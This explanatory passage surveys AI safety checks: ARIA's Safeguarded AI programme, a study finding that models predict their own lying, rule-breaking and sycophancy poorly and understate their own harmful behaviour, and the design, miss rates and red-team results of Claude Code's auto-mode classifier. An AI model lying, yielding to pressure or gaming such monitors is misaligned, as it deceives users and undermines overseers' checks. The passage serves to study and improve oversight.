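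While running, the system can also compare the model with observations. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann lists this as one aim of a programme she directs at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. If demand reached 97 megawatts when the model allowed at most 95, operators would have some warning. The warning helps if they still have time to reconnect the line, but not if the damage is immediate and permanent. Ammann also expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants better tools to help people examine them.

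ARIA's programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In November 2025, while Dalrymple was still director, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced a change of course because general AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

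### Could a model inspect itself?

World models and policies take a lot of work. If a language model could predict its own behaviour, a developer could instead describe a situation, ask the model what it would do, and withhold its tools if the answer was bad.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such predictions with twelve model set-ups from six laboratories, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They used nine evaluations, which covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, breaking a company's rules and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations and compared the results with its predictions. The table gives the average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions were useless for telling the situations apart.

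| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model describes itself, given a summary of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model describes AI agents in general, given the same summary | 0.16 |
| Model describes itself, given its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, given those same results | 0.28 |
| Model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model describes AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
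| Average of what other models predict about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models could predict AI agents' behavior to some extent but showed little special ability to predict their own. Larger models were no better at this. Scores were low partly because the test was hard, since the models were given only the opening situation in the longer tasks. But this doesn't explain why they did no better on questions about themselves.

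The models also tended to underestimate their own bad behaviour, and a checker with this bias would approve too much. Their estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give up a correct answer under pressure 0 percent of the time in every school subject.

Earlier experiments were more encouraging. In one, Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. They asked about hypothetical replies, for example what the second character of the reply would be, according to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result shows some privileged access, but not that the models are explicitly aware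 of how they work. It also describes a harder test by Rudolf Laine and colleagues, in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow, and all of them did only slightly better than chance.

Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour can help, but only for the kind of behaviour in that record. The training also changed how the model behaved, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

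The alternative is to run the model and see what it does. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models largely fail to estimate what they would have decided under different circumstances. Its remedy is to let a model send the altered question to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer. A developer could run such a copy, with its tools disconnected, before allowing an action. But one run shows only one possible answer, because a model may respond differently the next time.

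### Checks in deployed agents

Developers already use a separate model to check an agent's actions. Anthropic launched "auto mode" for its coding agent Claude Code on 24 March 2026 (Willison 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Before this, users normally had to approve each command or turn off the approval prompts altogether.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the user's project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the rest. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about actions that look dangerous.

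The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve a call, and text planted on a web page doesn't reach it. CaMeL's planner has similar protection, but in Claude Code the agent reads the page, so another check scans the page and warns the agent about suspicious instructions. The classifier also examines tasks that one agent gives to another, because the second agent would otherwise treat them as the user's request.

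Anthropic provides more than twenty rules about what to block, and users can change them. By default the classifier trusts only the current code repository. An organisation can list other repositories, storage and domains it trusts, and set fixed rules that run before the classifier.

Anthropic published these error rates for the quick decision alone and for the complete classifier:

| Test | Quick decision | Complete classifier |
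|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removes most false rejections but lets more dangerous actions through. At a false-rejection rate of 0.4 percent, an agent that attempts 500 harmless actions would be refused about twice. The agent can usually find another way, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. The 17 percent figure is less certain because it represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

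In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared auto mode's classifier with human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one of the approval prompts in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. After 50 or more prompts, the testers refused only about 5 percent of the dangerous commands. They weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, so ordinary users may be more careful. Even so, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission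 prompts.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for attacks that the classifier missed. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7 percent of Apollo's artificial attacks, down from 12 percent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With Auto-review, OpenAI's similar check for its coding agent Codex, 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19.03 percent without it.

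This comparison shows more about the models than about the checks. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09 percent of the time, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems in active use.
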